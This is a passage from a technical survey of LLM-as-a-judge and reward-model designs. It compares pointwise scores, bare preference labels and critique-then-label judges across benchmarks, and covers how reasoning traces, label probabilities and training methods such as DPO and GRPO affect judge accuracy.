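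A judge that scores responses separately may also hold them to different standards if it chooses its criteria after reading each response. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, have the judge write criteria from the prompt alone and apply them to every response. They first tried this by prompting Qwen3-Max. Compared with an ordinary critique and score, shared criteria added 0.6 points on RewardBench (two responses per prompt), 3.1 on RewardBench 2 (four responses) and 3.2 on RM-Bench (six responses).

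They then trained a 4B judge, CE-RM-4B, which scores responses from 0 to 10 in half points. They trained it briefly by imitation, then by reinforcement learning on about 5,700 preference pairs. For each pair, the judge writes four sets of criteria and, under each set, two evaluations of each response. Suppose that under one set the chosen response gets 8 and 7, and the rejected one gets 7.5 and 6. The 8 is higher than both rejected scores, so that evaluation earns a reward of 1. The 7 is higher than only one of them, so it earns 0.5. The criteria earn 0.75 because the chosen response wins three of the four comparisons. Pair labels can therefore be used to train a judge that never sees two responses together. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes a similar method that compares each score with the other response's average score.

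### Sampling several critiques

A judge that writes critiques can write several for the same response, and the developer can average the resulting scores. With a trained layer, this adds little. Ankner and colleagues averaged over up to 16 critiques and found no improvement in best-of-N results. On RewardBench, only the reasoning tasks improved, by at most 0.70 points at 8B and 0.49 at 70B. On those tasks, accuracy rose consistently only for responses of one or two sentences, and it fell for longer ones after eight critiques. Repeated sampling lowered the MM-RLHF model's accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to occasional bad critiques.

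Sampling several judgments appears to help written scores much more than scores from a reward layer. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, going from one sampled judgment to eight added 0.3 points for CLoud and 2.7 for DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its scores. They explain that CLoud's reward layer gives nearly the same number even when the critiques differ a lot. Written scores vary more from run to run, and adding them up makes the scale finer, since the sum of eight scores from 1 to 10 has 73 possible values instead of ten.

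However, part of that 2.7-point gain only makes up for the randomness of sampling. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 67.9 with a single sampled judgment but 69.9 with its most likely judgment. Using eight samples raised the average to 70.6, which is 0.7 points above the most likely judgment, and using 32 samples increased that margin to 1.1 points. Training a second model to rate the 32 judgments and counting only the better half raised the average to 72.8.

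CE-RM-4B gained more from fewer samples. Averaging four scores raised its mean over five benchmarks from 77.4 to 80.2. Hu and colleagues say this is largely because averaging breaks ties, and the gains were largest on benchmarks that make no allowance for ties.

### Scores as training rewards

Reinforcement learning is the main reason scores remain in use. An algorithm such as GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and needs a number for each. A pointwise judge scores n responses in n calls, while comparing every pair takes n(n−1)/2 calls. For 64 responses, pointwise scoring takes 64 calls and pairwise comparison takes 2,016, or 4,032 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. These calls recur at every training step, and each may include a long critique. *IRPM* cites the computation required for pairwise comparison as its reason for training a pointwise judge.

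The comparisons must also be converted into numerical rewards. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a baseline in which each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Judging only some of the pairs takes less compute, but *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that a response's reward then depends on which other responses it was compared with.

Pairwise judging also discards information that can be useful in training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers judges that check a response against a list of criteria. The results for two responses are enough to work out a preference, but the preference alone doesn't show which criteria each response met.

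Pairwise judges often look better on benchmarks. In *WorldReasonBench* (2026), which tests judges of generated videos, the best pairwise judge agreed with people on 74.35% of pairs, excluding ties, which was higher than any pointwise judge. The paper still recommends pointwise scoring for training reward models because it gives each video a calibrated score.

Hu and colleagues go further and argue that reliance on pairwise judging is a main reason why judges with impressive benchmark scores disappoint in reinforcement learning. The disappointment itself is a finding they cite from Wen and colleagues, and their case against pairwise judges rests mostly on the cost of comparisons. In their own experiment they trained Qwen3-8B with rewards from three judges, in groups of eight responses:

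| Source of rewards | Arena-Hard | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 66.5 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger-1, 32B | 74.7 | 39.4 |
| Hu and colleagues' judge without shared criteria | 72.1 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM-4B | 77.6 | 49.1 |

A 4B judge gave better rewards than a judge eight times its size, and shared criteria clearly helped. But all three judges were pointwise, so the experiment doesn't show that a pairwise judge would have done worse.

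The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) provides evidence for the opposite view. Its team trained a model with GRPO and compared each response with one fixed anchor response, which takes only n calls for n responses. The order was the same for every response to a prompt, so any preference the judge had for the first or second position affected the whole group equally and canceled out. These pairwise verdicts worked better than pointwise scores, which fell within about a quarter of the available range in each group. GRPO usually rescales rewards by their spread, but when real differences are small, this also magnifies the judge's random errors. The team also tried using the strength of the judge's preference as the reward, but it was near the maximum even when the responses barely differed.

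The anchor removes the cost argument against pairwise judging, but other problems remain. The judge favored longer responses, so the team subtracted a penalty for length. And if the model starts to beat the anchor nearly every time, the verdicts no longer distinguish between the model's responses.

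## Bare preference labels

To output just "A" or "B", a bare-label judge needs a single forward pass, like a scalar reward model, but no new output layer. The ordinary final layer already gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. If "A" has the logit z_A and "B" has z_B, the probability of A, leaving all other tokens aside, is

P(A) = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B)) = σ(z_A − z_B)

For the two answers about the people in the picture, logits of 2.1 and 0.9 would give σ(1.2) = 0.77. Unlike the printed verdict "A", this probability also shows that the preference is moderate.

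The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, but z_A isn't a score for response A alone. Both logits depend on the whole input, so both can change if response B changes or if the responses swap places. A label judge can therefore compare the two responses directly, but its preferences can depend on their order and can form cycles, which the scalar model rules out.

A developer can prompt a general model for labels or fine-tune one on preference pairs by minimising −log P(gold label). The fine-tuning data can include each pair in both orders, so that favouring "A" regardless of content does not lower the loss. A fair test of fine-tuned label judges must compare them with other types of judges trained on the same pairs, but most of the evidence on omitting the reasoning comes from prompted general models.

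### Using the label probabilities

The simplest way to read the verdict is to take the likeliest token and discard the probabilities. With two labels and a single run, the probabilities would pick the same winner. They matter when the developer runs the judge in both orders, the usual way to guard against position bias. If response A gets a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the two labels disagree and the result is a tie, but A wins if the developer averages the probabilities, because its average is 0.65.

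Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the benefit of averaging label probabilities across the two response orders. Their Llama-3.1-8B judge wrote a short explanation and then chose A, B or a tie. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they combined the printed labels from the two orders, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities before choosing a label. Averaging also removed most of the cycles. When the judge had only two labels, 23.4% of its verdicts on three MT-Bench responses were cyclic with printed labels, compared with 4.0% with averaged probabilities. For GPT-4o the figures were 2.6% and 0.7%.

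For the open models without reasoning, Wang and colleagues supplied the opening words of the output so that the verdict was the next token and they could read its probabilities. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. Twenty tokens are enough for two labels, but on a scale from 1 to 99 they left out about a tenth of GPT-4o's probability when the judge gave no explanation.

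### With and without a written explanation

The main experiment used four judges: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, an open model trained specifically for judging. The test sets were the 2,985 pairs of RewardBench and the 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which all human votes agreed. A correct verdict counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

Each judge worked in three settings: scoring each response separately from 1 to 9, scoring both in one output, and naming the better one. Each setting had two prompts, one for a short explanation followed by a verdict and one for the verdict alone. In the two pairwise settings, the judge received every pair in both orders.

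The table shows accuracy in percent when the developer averages over the judgment distribution. In each cell, the first number is accuracy with the explanation and the second is accuracy without it.

| Judge | Test | Separate scores | Joint scores | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 87.4 / 88.0 | 87.1 / 87.6 | 88.6 / 90.5 |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 83.6 / 83.2 | 86.3 / 86.8 | 87.3 / 85.9 |
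| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 72.7 / 79.3 | 72.1 / 76.8 | 74.2 / 68.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 78.7 / 81.5 | 82.3 / 81.2 | 80.0 / 76.5 |
| Mistral-7B | RewardBench | 63.8 / 72.1 | 68.1 / 71.0 | 63.9 / 59.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | 62.6 / 74.0 | 80.0 / 80.4 | 73.5 / 65.5 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | RewardBench | 64.6 / 75.2 | 70.5 / 70.8 | 69.7 / 48.8 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | MT-Bench | 72.1 / 81.6 | 78.3 / 80.9 | 75.4 / 33.4 |

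Judges that gave scores usually did better without writing an explanation. This was true in 30 of 40 cases, where a case is one judge in one scoring setting on MT-Bench or on one of RewardBench's four parts. The 40 cases aren't independent tests, but the direction of the effect is clear.

All three small judges labeled preferences more accurately with an explanation. Without one, Llama's accuracy fell most on RewardBench's reasoning part, from 78.3% to 64.6%, but rose on ordinary chat, from 90.5% to 93.0%. Prometheus fell to 33.4% on MT-Bench, well below guessing. GPT-4o did better with a bare label in all four parts of RewardBench, even reasoning (93.6% against 93.0%), but on MT-Bench an explanation raised its accuracy by 1.4 points.

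Wang and colleagues think that comparing two responses at once takes a more capable judge, so small judges need the written explanation to do it. The joint-scoring results are consistent with this. A judge that writes one score and then the other has already done a little intermediate work, and Llama reached 76.8% on RewardBench this way without an explanation, eight points higher than with a bare label.

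They recommend bare labels for a large judge and separate scores without reasoning for a small one. For Llama, separate scores without reasoning beat labels with an explanation on both test sets. So if a developer wants a verdict from a small general model using little compute, an averaged score looks better than a label.

### Why an explanation can hurt

The proposed cause is that writing an explanation commits the judge to one line of argument. Before the explanation, the judge may give A only a slightly higher probability than B. Once it has written that A is more accurate, "A" is almost the only label that fits the text, so the label probabilities no longer show how close the decision was.

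The distribution's spread shrinks when the judge writes an explanation. Wang and colleagues measured spread as a standard deviation, with the judgment options rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A 50–50 split between two labels has a spread of 0.5, a 90–10 split has 0.3, and complete certainty has 0. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's average spread on labels fell from 0.065 without an explanation to 0.002 with one. Llama's fell from 0.318 to 0.215.

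If the lost spread contains useful information, removing the explanation should help most when the developer uses the whole distribution. This was true for separate scores on RewardBench, where removing the explanation raised accuracy, averaged over the four judges, by 6.5 points for the mean score but only 1.4 points for the most likely score.

GPT-4o's probabilities were also better calibrated when it gave only a label. Omitting the explanation lowered the mean squared difference between its predicted preference and the human label from 0.094 to 0.077 on RewardBench and from 0.136 to 0.101 on MT-Bench, although the bare labels were slightly less accurate on MT-Bench. For Llama, omitting the explanation raised this error on both benchmarks. GPT-4o's spread also correlated slightly better with human disagreement without an explanation, but the correlation was weak in both cases (0.27 without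 and 0.19 with).

Narrowing can't fully explain the results, though, because the explanation also narrowed Llama's label distribution, and its labels got more accurate. For a small judge, reasoning in the text can help accuracy more than the lost information hurts it.

There is also a catch in how to read the 0.002. The judge wrote one explanation per input, taking the likeliest token at each step, and the probabilities describe the label after that particular text. The judge's overall probability of A is an average over all the critiques c it might have written:

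P(A | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · P(A | x, c)

Here x is the prompt and both responses. If seven critiques in ten lead firmly to A and three lead firmly to B, each run looks certain, though the overall probability of A is 0.7. Sampling many critiques and averaging would recover some of the lost spread. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and they used only one prompt design per setting. Their result applies to a short explanation written once, a fairly weak form of reasoning.

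### Ties on different scales

Using the judge's most likely score is a poor choice partly because it often produces ties. Suppose the judge gives one response a probability of 0.6 for a score of 7 and 0.4 for 8, and gives the other 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the mean scores are 7.4 and 6.6.

The table shows how often the likeliest scores tied on RewardBench when the judge scored responses separately.

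| Judge | Explanation | Scale 1–9 | Scale 1–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 13% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 27% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 35% | 24% |

For the pairs that tied on the 9-point scale without an explanation, comparing mean scores still gave the right preference 72% of the time with GPT-4o and 69% with Llama, so most of these pairs weren't evenly matched.

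Having eleven times as many values doesn't necessarily make ties rare, because judges don't use most of them. On the 99-point scale, GPT-4o gave each multiple of five an average probability of 0.036 on MT-Bench, and each number next to one only 0.002. The longer scale reduces ties much more when the mean is rounded to a whole number. With this method and no explanation, GPT-4o's tie rate fell from 16% on the short scale to 3% on the long one, and Llama's fell from 26% to 7%.

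A judge that chooses between two labels always names a winner in a single run. With an explanation and averaged probabilities, Llama's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% with two labels to 73.2% with a tie option added, and to 70.0% with five options that also distinguished slight from clear preferences. The number of options made little difference to GPT-4o's accuracy.

### Turning a reasoning trace on and off

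The judges in that experiment wrote a short explanation because the prompt asked for one. Many newer models can produce a much longer reasoning trace that the user can turn on or off, which allows a cleaner comparison of the same model with and without the trace.

Jayarao and colleagues ran it on three small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Every RewardBench pair appeared in both orders. The results for the 4B judge were:

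| Part of RewardBench | Accuracy, trace off | Accuracy, trace on | Computation with trace on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 1.5 times |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 1.9 times |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 1.5 times |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 2.5 times |

On average, the trace added about 10 points at every model size. It rarely turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. On hard chat, the 4B judge was right only with the trace on 22.5% of pairs and right only without it on 4.0%. The trace also helped in other languages, raising the score from 75.6% to 84.5% on a sample of a 23-language version of the benchmark. But reasoning isn't enough when the model is too weak. The 0.6B judge stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety with or without the trace.

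Most of the other ways of helping the 4B judge improved it less for the computation they used. Seven worked examples in the prompt added 4.5 points for about eight times the computation, and combining three runs added about one point for three times the computation. A reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about six points for only 1.4 times the computation, excluding what was used to write the reference. On safety, the judge scored 95.3% with a list of criteria and 87.7% with the trace. Jayarao and colleagues say this is because judging a refusal mostly means applying a policy, which the list spells out.

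Reasoning also made the 4B judge harder to sway. The tests added an irrelevant cue to the input and measured how consistent the verdicts remained:

| Cue | Consistency, trace off | Consistency, trace on |
|---|---|---|
| "90% of people" prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| A well-known name attached to a response | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| A social group attached to a response | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| An irrelevant story about one assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% |
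| Padding added to the worse response | 73.9% | 83.5% |

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Wang and colleagues, because a long trace can beat a short explanation even if, for a strong judge, a short explanation is no better than none. Jayarao and colleagues compared long reasoning with short, while Wang and colleagues compared short reasoning with none. Even with its trace off, the Qwen judge wrote something before its verdict. On ordinary chat, its output then took about a quarter as much computation as with the trace on, far more than a single letter needs.

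### When reasoning helps, by task

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, made a similar comparison on three benchmarks, with Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. With reasoning, overall accuracy rose from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B judge, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B one, and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B one. The gains were largest relative to cost in math and coding. In safety and knowledge they were small, and reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. Here too, the "non-reasoning" prompt asked for a short explanation, so the study provides little direct evidence about bare labels.

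Two cases suggest why the task matters so much. In one math pair, the problem required counting how many times 7 divides into the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. With the trace off, the judge preferred the wrong solution because its explanations were more detailed. With the trace on, the judge calculated 7 + 1 = 8 itself and found that the detailed solution had undercounted the contribution of 49. In another pair, one response attributed the red color of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. A judge that knows this fact has nothing to work out, so both modes got it right.

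Reasoning can also lead a judge to prefer the wrong response. On a medical multiple-choice question, the judge with a short explanation chose the better response, but the judge with a longer reasoning trace considered side issues, settled on a different answer to the question and rejected that response.

Zhang and colleagues count generated tokens and found that reasoning increased them about six times for the 4B and 8B judges and 19 times for the 1.7B judge. The figures from Jayarao and colleagues are lower because they include the computation for reading the input, which is the same with and without reasoning. The number of generated tokens is more relevant to a developer who pays mainly for output or has to wait for it.

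A judge can save tokens by reasoning only about the pairs where it helps. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, called a router, to choose those pairs. In a test with two Llama-based 8B judges, one of them a reasoning model, the router reached 80.4% accuracy and used 2.5 times as many tokens as the non-reasoning judge. Reasoning about every pair gave 79.9% accuracy and used 4.1 times as many. Asking the judge itself whether it needed to reason did not help, because the Qwen models answered yes more than 99% of the time.

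Work on judges of images and text has found similar results. *Multi-Crit* (2025) compared thinking and non-thinking versions of two model families, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. Thinking helped smaller judges more than larger ones, which gained little. The gains were also bigger on reasoning tasks with verifiable answers than on open-ended writing.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured consistency instead of accuracy, using 650 questions with six answers each and no human labels. Raising the reasoning effort of the open model gpt-oss-120b from low to high made its verdicts somewhat more consistent. Consistency improved more when the judge wrote its criteria once per question and applied them to every pair of answers. The share of pairs on which its verdict changed after the two answers were swapped fell by 16.1%.

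### Where a bare label is enough

A bare label is probably enough when a strong general model compares ordinary chat responses, refusals or simple factual answers. On such pairs in RewardBench, GPT-4o did no worse without a critique, and its label probabilities were better calibrated. The case for a bare label is strongest when the developer can read those probabilities and average them over both orders of the responses. Much of the advantage is lost if only the printed letter is available.

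It is less clear whether bare labels are enough for math and code. GPT-4o did fine with them on RewardBench's reasoning part, but most of those pairs compare correct code with buggy code, and strong judges already score above 90% there. On the harder pairs in JudgeBench, o3-mini scored more than 11 points higher with high reasoning effort than with low. A judge of any size should reason before giving a label if it has to find an error several steps into a solution.

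For a prompted model of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, a bare label is a bad default. It may be adequate for easy chat, where Llama scored 93.0%, but the same judge scored 44.1% on hard chat. Fine-tuning on labels could change this, since the model can then learn the comparison instead of relying on the prompt.

None of these experiments shows where between 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o the switch happens, and none includes the strongest models of late 2026. If the pattern holds, those models should need written reasoning on fewer kinds of pairs than GPT-4o did, but this extrapolates from one large model released in 2024.

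## A critique followed by a preference label

A critique-then-label judge's overall probability of choosing A is the average of its probabilities of choosing A after each critique it might write, weighted by how likely it is to write that critique. There are too many possible critiques to compute this average exactly, but a few sampled critiques give an estimate.

Suppose a judge compares the two answers about the people in the picture three times. Its first critique praises A for being concise, and the judge then gives A a probability of 0.98. The second makes the same point in other words and leads to 0.95. The third praises B for explaining the illusion and leads to 0.04. The average is (0.98 + 0.95 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.66, so the judge is much less certain than the first run alone suggests. Most of the uncertainty is about which critique the judge will write, so the label probabilities after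 a single critique don't reflect it.

### Voting over several critiques

A developer can average the probabilities, as in the example, or count the labels and take the majority. The two methods usually agree, because most critiques lead to a probability close to 0 or 1. Counting also works when the developer can't see the probabilities.

If a judge picks A in 66% of runs, a majority of five runs picks A 78% of the time, and a majority of 33 runs picks it about 97% of the time. Voting makes the verdict more stable by reinforcing the judge's existing leaning. If B is the right answer, a single run is correct 34% of the time, and a majority of 33 runs only about 3%. Voting still raises accuracy overall because a good judge leans the right way on most of the pairs it is unsure about.

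*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of taking 32 votes from an 8B Llama 3.1 judge. After training on general chat, voting added 1.6 points on similar pairs and 3.8 on RewardBench. After training on math, code and logic, it added 4.6 and 4.9 points, respectively. The gains from 5 or 16 votes were smaller in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which tests judges of short stories. Those judges wrote one critique per verdict when they supplied training rewards.

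### Imitating critiques

The training methods differ in how they change the critiques a judge writes and the labels that follow from them. Supervised fine-tuning starts from a fixed critique c and label for an input x, and minimises

loss = −log p(c | x) − log p(label | x, c)

A critique may have hundreds of tokens while the label has one, so most of this loss comes from the wording of the critique. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* that this dilutes the training signal for the few tokens that decide the verdict.

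Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a related problem in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*. A correct judgment of one pair may say that answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better, while a correct judgment of another pair says the same with the answers swapped. A model can learn the shared sentence pattern without learning which version fits a given pair. When they trained Qwen2-7B only on its own correct judgments, its accuracy rose from 53.6% to 54.6% on creative tasks and from 63.4% to 64.2% on math.

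Training a judge on a stronger model's critiques doesn't necessarily make it better. Before any training, Mahan and colleagues' Llama judge scored 67.8% on UltraFeedback, a collection of 61,000 general preference pairs, by writing its own critiques. After training entirely on GPT-4's reasoning, it scored 62.6%. It scored 71.7% when GPT-4 wrote only the first round of training critiques and the later rounds used the judge's own correct ones.

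Mahan and colleagues also tried showing a model the gold label and asking it to write a critique that justified it, which is how GPT-4o produced TruthfulJudge's training critiques. The resulting judge matched their best one on familiar prompts but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. They suspect that these critiques differ too much from what the judge would write itself, so on new tasks it writes critiques unlike those it learned from. CLoud's loss of accuracy with teacher critiques supports this explanation.

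Imitation is more useful as a short first stage. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) started with 10,000 preference pairs and kept those that a judge got wrong at least once in three tries. Removing near-duplicates and checking accuracy left 707 pairs, for which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning. Training on these alone raised Llama-3-8B from 68.8% to 76.5% on RewardBench. Replacing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with DeepSeek-V3's, or removing it, made the judge substantially worse.

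### Learning from right and wrong judgments

For a right judgment j⁺ and a wrong one j⁻, each consisting of a critique and a label, the loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) is

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(j⁺) / π₀(j⁺)] − β · log[π(j⁻) / π₀(j⁻)] )

Here π is the probability under the judge in training, π₀ is the probability under the frozen copy, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference between them. Text that is equally likely in both kinds of judgment largely cancels out, so the judge has to learn how the two kinds differ.

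Ye and colleagues used this loss to train Con-J. They had Qwen2-7B write eight judgments of each preference pair and matched correct judgments with incorrect ones. If all eight chose the same response, there was nothing to match, so they also told the model which response to favor, once correctly and once incorrectly. Con-J reached 72.4% on creative tasks and 85.0% on math, compared with 61.3% and 77.4% without these hints.

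Mahan and colleagues found a similar advantage. On UltraFeedback, their judge scored 73.9% after DPO and 67.4% after imitating only its own correct judgments.

Wang, Xu and colleagues trained a family of judges called SFR-Judge on right and wrong judgments by Llama-3.1-70B. Of their 680,000 training items, 70% compare judgments with critiques and 15% compare the same labels with the critiques removed. In the rest, the model reconstructs the original responses from a judgment. The ablation for the 8B judge shows its average accuracy on seven pairwise benchmarks:

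| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.3% |
| Imitation only | 73.2% |
| Full method without label-only items | 76.3% |
| Full method without reconstruction | 80.3% |
| Full method | 80.9% |

Label-only training items added 4.6 points, even though the judge wrote critiques when tested. The trained judges also lost little pairwise accuracy when prompted to skip the critique. The critique mattered more when the judges rated a single response, which fits the idea that a second response gives the judge something to compare against.

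In an earlier version, using wrong judgments from the 70B model instead of an 8B model also raised accuracy from 77.6% to 78.8% and order consistency from 80.7% to 85.9%. Wang and colleagues think the stronger model's mistakes are harder to tell from correct judgments, so the judge learns more from them.

### Rewarding the correct label

If a correct label earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward in reinforcement learning is

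Σ_c p(c | x) · p(gold label | x, c) = P(gold label | x)

so this training raises the judge's overall probability of the gold label. Suppose the three runs in the example end in A, A and B, and A is correct. The rewards are 1, 1 and 0, which GRPO rescales to 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. The algorithm then makes the first two critiques more likely and the third less likely, without anyone having to write a model critique.

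The formula also suggests that this kind of training would do little for a label-only judge. Without critiques to sum over, ordinary fine-tuning on the gold label already raises P(gold label | x) directly.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges this way on prompts with and without checkable answers, turning both into judging tasks with a known correct verdict. Rewarding correct verdicts was enough for the judges to learn to list criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck whether the responses were right, without being given examples of these steps.

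Think-J adds a penalty of 0.5 when the judge breaks the required output format. Removing this penalty lowered RewardBench accuracy from 90.5% to 79.4% for a 32B judge and from 85.3% to 81.6% for a 7B one. Huang and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge for estimating how strong the preference was, which helped the 32B judge by one point and made the 7B judge slightly worse.

To reward consistency, Raychev and colleagues doubled the reward for correct verdicts when most runs were right in both response orders. The bonus had practically no effect because it doubles every correct reward in a group together, and GRPO then rescales the group. For example, if six of eight runs are right, their rewards are 1 without the bonus and 2 with it, but both become 0.58 after rescaling.

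CompassJudger-2 is a cheaper approximation to reinforcement learning. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, had a 72B model write eight judgments per pair and kept the correct ones. Their judge imitates these, with an extra loss on the label:

loss = max(0, 10 − log p(gold label) + log p(wrong label))

This loss reaches zero only when the gold label is about 22,000 times as likely as the wrong one. Adding it raised the 7B judge's average over four benchmarks from 69.9 to 72.1, with most of the gain coming from RMB. The formula comes from reinforcement learning but leaves out the critique on the grounds that the reward depends only on the label, which is incomplete reasoning because the critique affects which label follows. The extra loss mainly trains the judge to assign a very high probability to one label after it has written a critique, which makes its label probabilities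 less informative.

The method in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the label reward by a second reward for the critique's reasons.

### Comparisons on the same training data

Several experiments compare the forms using the same base model and training data.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) concerns creative writing. It uses pairs of stories posted on Reddit in reply to the same prompt, and counts the story with more upvotes as better. To make this less arbitrary, the researchers kept only pairs where the winner had clearly more upvotes even though it was posted later and had less time to collect them. They also removed pairs until longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. GPT-4.1 wrote the critiques used for training.

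The strongest comparison from 2026 uses the same model to judge both with and without a critique. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen 3 models to give a label as their first token. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the same models to write a critique before the label whenever the word "tie" follows the prompt.

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Similar pairs" means held-out pairs from the same source as the training data. A dash means the experiment did not include that form.

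| Source | Base model | Training data | Test set | Scalar | Bare label | Critique-then-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | 120,000 creative pairs | Similar pairs | 69.4 | – | 72.4 |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | 50,000 math pairs | Similar pairs | 84.8 | – | 85.0 |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | 50,000 code pairs | Similar pairs | 69.4 | – | 70.1 |
| Mahan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | Similar pairs | 73–74 | 73–74 | 73.9 |
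| Mahan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Below 78.9 | 78.9 | 81.9 |
| Mahan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | UltraInteract (math, code, logic) | Similar pairs | About 94 | About 94 | 90.2 |
| Mahan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | UltraInteract | RewardBench, reasoning | Below 50 | 70.8 | 87.2 |
| Fein and colleagues | Llama 8B, Qwen 7B | 43,827 story pairs | 2,480 newer story pairs | 78 | 78 | 72 |
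| Huang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 79.7 | 72.2 | 81.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | HelpSteer2 | RewardBench | 83.9 | 54.6 | 84.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 79.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HelpSteer2 | RewardBench | 77.3 | 83.5 | 85.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 20,000 pairs | Average of three benchmarks | – | 76.9 | 81.5 |
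| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 20,000 pairs | Average of three benchmarks | – | 77.6 | 84.2 |

Huang and colleagues also tested CLoud, a critique-then-score judge, which scored between 77.2% and 80.6%. Think-J scored 0.7 to 8.0 points higher in every comparison.

Critique-then-label has the highest score in most rows, but some of the leads are tiny. Two experimental choices also favor it. Mahan and colleagues used 32 votes for the generative judges, which helps most when critiques vary. Huang and colleagues trained Think-J with two methods and reported the better result, so its 0.2-point lead over the scalar model on HelpSteer2 means very little. In the DeepSeek comparison described earlier, which is not in the table, the critique-then-label judge scored slightly below the scalar model.

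### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

When the test pairs resemble the training pairs, a critique adds little. Con-J's only statistically significant lead over the scalar model is three points, on creative tasks. On UltraFeedback, the trained judges score about the same, and on UltraInteract the critique lowers the score by about four points.

Before training, the same Llama model scored 52.3% on UltraFeedback when it gave only a label and 67.8% when it wrote a critique first. Fine-tuning on labels closed this gap completely, so a small model that does better with written reasoning when prompted may do just as well without it after training, at least on familiar prompts.

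The critique helps more when the test prompts differ from the training prompts. After training on UltraFeedback, the critique-then-label judge beat the bare-label judge by 3.0 points on RewardBench. But voting alone added 3.8 points there, so a single critique might have done no better than a bare label.

After training on UltraInteract, the critique-then-label judge led by 16.4 points on RewardBench's reasoning part. That is more than three times what voting added, which makes this result much harder to dismiss. The untrained model had scored 76.6% there by writing critiques, better than the judge trained on bare labels. The scalar model fell below 50% despite getting about 94% on familiar problems, apparently because it had learned features of the training responses that didn't indicate correctness elsewhere.

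### Reasoning tasks

Think-J's results on the reasoning part of RewardBench show why it matters which judge serves as the baseline:

| Base model and training data | Scalar | Bare label | Think-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 85.2 | 69.1 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 91.8 | 47.8 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | 76.9 | 61.3 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 61.4 | 75.8 | 80.4 |

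Think-J beats the bare-label judge in every comparison. Against the scalar reward model, it loses by 10 to 14 points with Llama and wins by 3 to 19 points with Qwen. These figures support the claim that reasoning tasks need a critique when the alternative is a bare label, but not when it is a scalar reward model.

The 30-point lead over the label-only judge in the second row is also misleading, because fine-tuning on only the labels in that data made Llama a worse judge, reducing its overall RewardBench score from 68.8% to 54.6%.

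Wu and colleagues' results give a better idea of the usual gap. Writing a critique added 4.4 points on RewardBench, 7.9 on RM-Bench and 7.3 on JudgeBench for the 8B model, and 4.6, 6.9 and 2.4 for the 4B model. The critique mode had an extra round of reinforcement learning, but that round hardly changed the label mode's accuracy, as one would expect if bare labels gain little from it.

Writing critiques and predicting labels seem to be skills that support each other. When Wu and colleagues skipped label training before reinforcement learning, the 4B judge's JudgeBench score with critiques fell from 69.4% to 55.1%, partly because the judge often failed to reach a clear verdict. This result and the label-only items in SFR-Judge's training suggest that developers should also train a critique-then-label judge on labels without critiques.

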